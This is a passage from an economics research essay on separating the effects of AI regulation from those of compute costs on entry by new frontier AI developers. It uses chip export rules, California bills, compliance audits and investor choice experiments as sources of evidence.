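These figures slightly overstate the loss, because when some firms stay out, the others can expect more profit, and a few of them would then enter. Ryan's model allows for this by solving for all the firms' decisions together.

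The estimated shortfall depends a good deal on the number of potential entrants. If five firms entered from a list of 50, the typical candidate would be an estimated $640 million short, compared with $1.16 billion if the list had 500 names. The estimated effect of a rule is less sensitive to the list's length. A rule that halved entry would appear to cost about $180 million with the short list and $125 million with the long one.

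Researchers can estimate a law's burden in dollars by comparing its effect on entry with that of a known rise in compute costs. Entry data alone show only whether one thing deters more firms than another. Suppose a $100 million rise in compute costs cuts entry by 20%, and a new law cuts it by 10%. The law then deters firms about as much as a $50 million rise in compute costs would. If developers' records show that they spend only $20 million on compliance, the other $30 million reflects delay, uncertainty or something else not in the records.

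The effects of rules and compute costs on entry can be separated only if the two sometimes move independently. If their correlation is 0.9, separating their effects takes about five times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated, and if it is 0.99, it takes 50 times as much. With about five entrants a year, there is too little data even at a correlation of 0.9.

Comparing developers in different places can partly separate the effects of rules from those of compute costs. The table shows how two recent changes affect four hypothetical developers, each planning to train a model above 10^25 FLOP.

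| Developer | November 2026 chip rule | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, sells only in China | Compute costs more | No |
| Beijing, also sells in Europe | Compute costs more | Yes |
| Paris, sells in Europe | Compute costs the same or less | Yes |
| Texas, sells only in America | Compute costs the same or less | No |

Real firms are harder to sort by which rules they face, because developers choose where to sell, China has AI rules of its own, and anyone in Europe can download a model whose weights are public.

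### Shocks to the cost of compute

The best recent candidate for a compute-only shock is the US rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips if they know a data center will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance."

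A chip's rating in those units is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H800 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is roughly 760 H800s. At 25% utilization, they would take about 20 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, far too slow to keep up with rivals. Garcia Herrero (2026) concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the limit covers almost any AI data center.

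The rule raises compute costs for one group of developers on a known date without changing any safety law. It is still an imperfect natural experiment, for four reasons.

At about the same time, American developers were making distillation, or training on their models' answers, harder. Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model partly because of those safeguards, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. In a simple before-and-after comparison, both companies' delays would look like effects of the chip rule.

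Data centers that lose Chinese customers look for others. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19. Developers elsewhere may therefore be paying less because of the rule, which would make them a poor comparison group. A model that uses the price each developer faces can handle this better than one that only labels firms as covered or not.

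The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia that it is pausing shipments for now, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A start-up in Singapore could therefore face higher costs even if it has no ties to China.

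Chinese firms adapted to earlier controls by stockpiling chips and finding ways to rent computing through the cloud, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). They also changed what they built. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them, and found that weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States around the main American policy announcements. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that need less compute. So as p rises, Q falls, and a company that gives its models away may also expect a different V.

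The rule is also too new to have had its full effect, because existing data centers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license for the Chinese customers they already serve.

I would still use the chip controls before any other compute shock, because they have moved in both directions. Washington imposed them in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 it relaxed them, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In its May guidance, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licenses when selling to Chinese-owned companies abroad. A steady trend, such as growing demand for AI, is hard to confuse with a cost that rises, falls and rises again.

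Public computing programs would give cleaner evidence of how compute costs affect entry, separately from rules. If a government scores applications for free computing time and funds everyone above a cut-off, the applicants just above and just below it should be similar apart from their compute costs. But a grant has to be large to matter to a frontier developer, few applicants will be close to the cut-off, and the government may attach conditions that, like rules, are costly to comply with.

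Cheaper training methods are a poor test of how costs affect entry, although they have probably changed the cost of entry more than any policy. They spread to everyone within months, so they lower each entrant's expected profit as well as its costs. They can also change which laws apply. If a better method cuts a training run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer saves a third of its compute bill and also escapes the EU's systemic-risk duties.

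### Shocks to the rules

Changes in the law that leave compute prices alone are easier to find, but each affects few firms or came with plenty of warning.

- **The veto of SB 1047.** Governor Newsom's 2024 veto removed a cost that investors had thought they might face, and chip prices had nothing to do with it. The date is clean. But investors could guess that a milder bill would follow, so a small reaction wouldn't prove that they thought SB 1047 cheap.
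- **SB 53's revenue threshold.** The increase from $100 million to $500 million helped only developers between the two figures, which makes a very clean comparison with hardly anyone in it.
- **Start dates.** Chip prices played no part in when the EU, New York and Illinois rules start, but founders and investors knew the dates long in advance. Illinois is the most useful, because its audit rule adds one expensive duty to laws that otherwise match.
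- **The June 2026 directive to Anthropic.** It came as a surprise and left compute costs alone. It covered a single incumbent for 19 days, though, so it could deter entrants only by making them fear the same treatment.

It would be a mistake to use the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, to isolate the effect of either regulation or compute costs on entry. The rule combined worldwide chip licensing with new controls on model weights, so announcing it and abandoning it four months later changed expected compute costs and expected regulation at the same time.

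None of these changes will produce enough new developers to count, so they are best studied through funding data. Investors' reactions in the weeks around each date can show whether a surprise about rules affects funding as much as a surprise about compute.

### Evidence that needs no model

Companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Ten developers of different sizes could log staff hours on each legal duty for a year and mark which work they would have done anyway. Their records would replace the guesses behind the $1.5 million, $20 million and $200 million compliance costs and give a measured cost elasticity instead of an assumed one.

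Invoices are harder to exaggerate than the hours a firm spends on compliance. Ewens and colleagues used audit fees to help estimate how compliance costs grow with firm size. Once Illinois's audits begin, the state could ask AI developers to disclose what they pay their auditors.

Two readers who didn't know the outcome could go through venture-capital firms' records of the start-ups they turned down, noting whether each file contains a forecast of compliance costs and how large those costs are next to the compute bill. The forecast is more trustworthy than the stated reason for a rejection, since "regulatory uncertainty" is a polite way to turn someone down. The records would still leave out founders who never pitched.

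A choice experiment can separately vary costs that rise together in practice. The researcher shows founders or investors pairs of hypothetical ventures and asks which they would back. One venture might need $800 million of compute and $10 million of compliance spending, and the other $750 million and $40 million, with launch dates and expected revenue also varying at random. If a dollar of compliance spending deters them as much as a dollar of compute, only the total matters. If it deters them three times as much, a $20 million compliance cost has the same effect as $60 million of compute, and the extra deterrence probably comes from fear of delay or of stricter rules later.

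The required sample is manageable. If 100 investors each make ten choices, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 1,000 choices carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. That is enough to detect a shift from an even split to about 57% preferring the venture with the lower compliance bill.

Investors risk no money on an imaginary venture, and those who dislike regulation may use their answers to oppose it. The researcher could describe the same $30 million to half the investors as insurance instead of compliance, and any difference between the two groups' answers would measure dislike of the word "compliance". The researcher could also promise to introduce each investor to real start-ups that match their choices, which would give them a reason to answer honestly.

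Timesheets, invoices and investors' forecasts can't show how many firms a law kept out, but they can help check a model's estimate of how much the law deters entry. If the model estimates that the law deters entry as much as a $150 million compute cost would, while these records all indicate a compliance cost of about $20 million, then either the law causes long delays or the estimate includes the effect of something else.

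### Predictions to fix in advance

With so few entrants, people could interpret almost any result afterward as support for their view. Before the 2027 data arrive, researchers should publish each view's predictions, their list of potential entrants, and the size of effect they would consider meaningful. For developers with billion-dollar budgets, I would call a law minor if the whole confidence interval for its cost is below $50 million of compute.

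Whether incumbents expand may be the best evidence of whether compute costs or rules are keeping entrants out. If expensive compute is the barrier in AI, incumbents should cut back their planned training runs too, much as existing banks opened fewer branches when new bank charters nearly stopped. If rules mainly burden newcomers, incumbents should expand in their place, as cement firms did in Ryan's simulations, where the average plant was about 7% larger under the higher entry costs.

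| Outcome | If rules entrench incumbents | If compute is the barrier | If the design of the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Falls when a law takes effect, at a given compute price | Follows compute prices, even where no law applies | Falls only under laws that cause delay or lack a size exemption |
| Funding | Falls for start-ups that expect to cross a threshold | Fewer and larger rounds wherever compute is expensive | Falls only for start-ups with duties before they have revenue |
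| Firms near thresholds | Cluster below most thresholds | No cluster | Cluster only where the duties above are expensive |
| Incumbents' own expansion | Continues or speeds up | Slows along with entry | Slows only where duties recur with every model |
| Acquisitions | Start-ups sell as they approach a threshold | Start-ups of all sizes sell, or trade shares for compute | Sales rise only near thresholds with a steep jump in cost |
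| Law's cost, measured in compute | Well above logged spending for most laws | Close to logged spending, and small | High for release holds, low for paperwork |
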